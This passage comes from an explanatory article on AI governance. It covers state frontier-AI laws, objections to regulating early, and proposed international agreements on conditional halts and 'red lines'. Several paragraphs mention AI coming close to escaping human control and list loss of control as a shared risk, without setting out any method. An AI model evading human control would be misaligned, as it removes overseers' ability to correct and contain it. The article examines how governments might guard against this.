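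The November elections may change how much public opinion counts. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have full control of six more states. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. If a new governor signs a bill with a release ban, the refusals in California and New York will look less like a general pattern.

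### The case that even these laws came too early

Opponents of frontier regulation think even conditional limits go too far. The Trump administration argues in Executive Order 14409 that burdensome rules would hold back American AI. According to The Standard, the order rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release but includes measures on national security risks. Trump describes AI as a race with China, and told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

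The opponents' most persuasive argument is that a conditional limit is only as good as the guess about which danger will appear and how to test for it. The people who designed these limits admit the guesses may be poor. Karnofsky wrote that today's evaluations and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two, and that the most important risks may not be the ones now receiving attention. Opponents can add that companies pay for paperwork every year, while the benefit depends on a test that may measure the wrong thing. Any lost benefits, such as a medical discovery that comes a year late, are also hard to count.

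SB 53's first year gives some support to the argument for waiting, because the law's definition of a reportable incident did not clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face. Lawmakers might have written a better definition if they had waited. But the July 2025 draft covered more incidents that injured no one, so the gap came at least as much from compromise as from ignorance.

The claim that the danger is hypothetical has become harder to defend since OpenAI placed Astra at Critical. The claim about burden is weak against SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, which can't stop a release and whose maximum fines are trivial for a leading company. It is stronger against a halt, because careful companies would obey one while others ignored it, as Karnofsky acknowledged, and no American law can stop a laboratory in China. Advocates of an effective halt therefore have to explain how it would work between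 governments.

### What carries over to an agreement between states

In 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed in TIME a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would include at least the United States and China. Members would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. A government that doubted the danger would give up little by signing, just as a company with the same doubts gives up little under an if-then law.

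Under a company framework, the developer that crosses a threshold first has to stop while its rivals catch up, the problem that led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause. If one crossing under the treaty obliged every member to halt, the leader would keep its lead. That would make the halt easier to accept, but each government would have to believe that the others had stopped.

Within a country, a court or regulator can demand a company's records. When a government breaks an international agreement, usually the only penalty is that the others stop complying too, which they can do only if they know about the breach. California and New York keep summaries of internal use confidential, so a foreign government would learn little from them. Such an agreement would therefore need shared inspections in place of subpoenas. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an agreement with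 China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

Leaders of AI companies have attached the same kind of condition to their support for a pause. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Amodei said much the same in February about a slowdown by other countries. Their support depends on what rivals do, whereas the limits in an if-then framework depend on what a model can do. An international halt would probably need both conditions, and a reluctant government could dispute either one.

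The most prominent campaign for an agreement between governments asks for prohibitions instead of conditional limits. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched at the UN in September 2025, defines red lines as bans on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". It calls for governments to agree on these bans by the end of 2026. Its signatories include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

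The organisers also argue that red lines are politically viable. They call them the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states can agree, because every government wants to avoid disasters that cross borders. Karnofsky's supporters say nearly the same about conditional limits. The two proposals also overlap, since the organisers treat the halt in OpenAI's framework as an early red line.

The treaties they cite as precedents mostly ban or phase out physical things, such as chemical weapons, landmines and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention oversaw the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. An AI model's abilities are harder to inspect, because two governments could run the same test and disagree about whether the testers had tried hard enough. A treaty might therefore have to rely more on computing power, which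 is a poor measure of danger but easier to count.

The organisers suggest that governments write the agreement into national law, with licensing, audits and penalties, while an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance. Domestic laws like SB 53 could provide part of this, because officials already receive companies' frameworks and could compare them. But a treaty that only required each country to enforce its companies' own promises would be as weak as the weakest framework.

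Governments may find it easier to agree on which dangers to cover. The organisers report that the same six topics came up at each of their workshops. Four of them match the risks that every signatory of the EU Code must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and large-scale manipulation. The other two were autonomous weapons and children's safety. The participants had chosen to attend a workshop on red lines, so their agreement is weak evidence of what governments that stayed away would accept.

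The clearest limit the United States and China have already accepted is unconditional. In 2024 their leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This limit is narrow, like the AI Act's prohibited practices, and neither side had to give up anything it was selling. By July 2026 the organisers had held six workshops in five countries and met diplomats from more than twenty, and they hoped to take the next step towards an agreement at the UN General Assembly in September.
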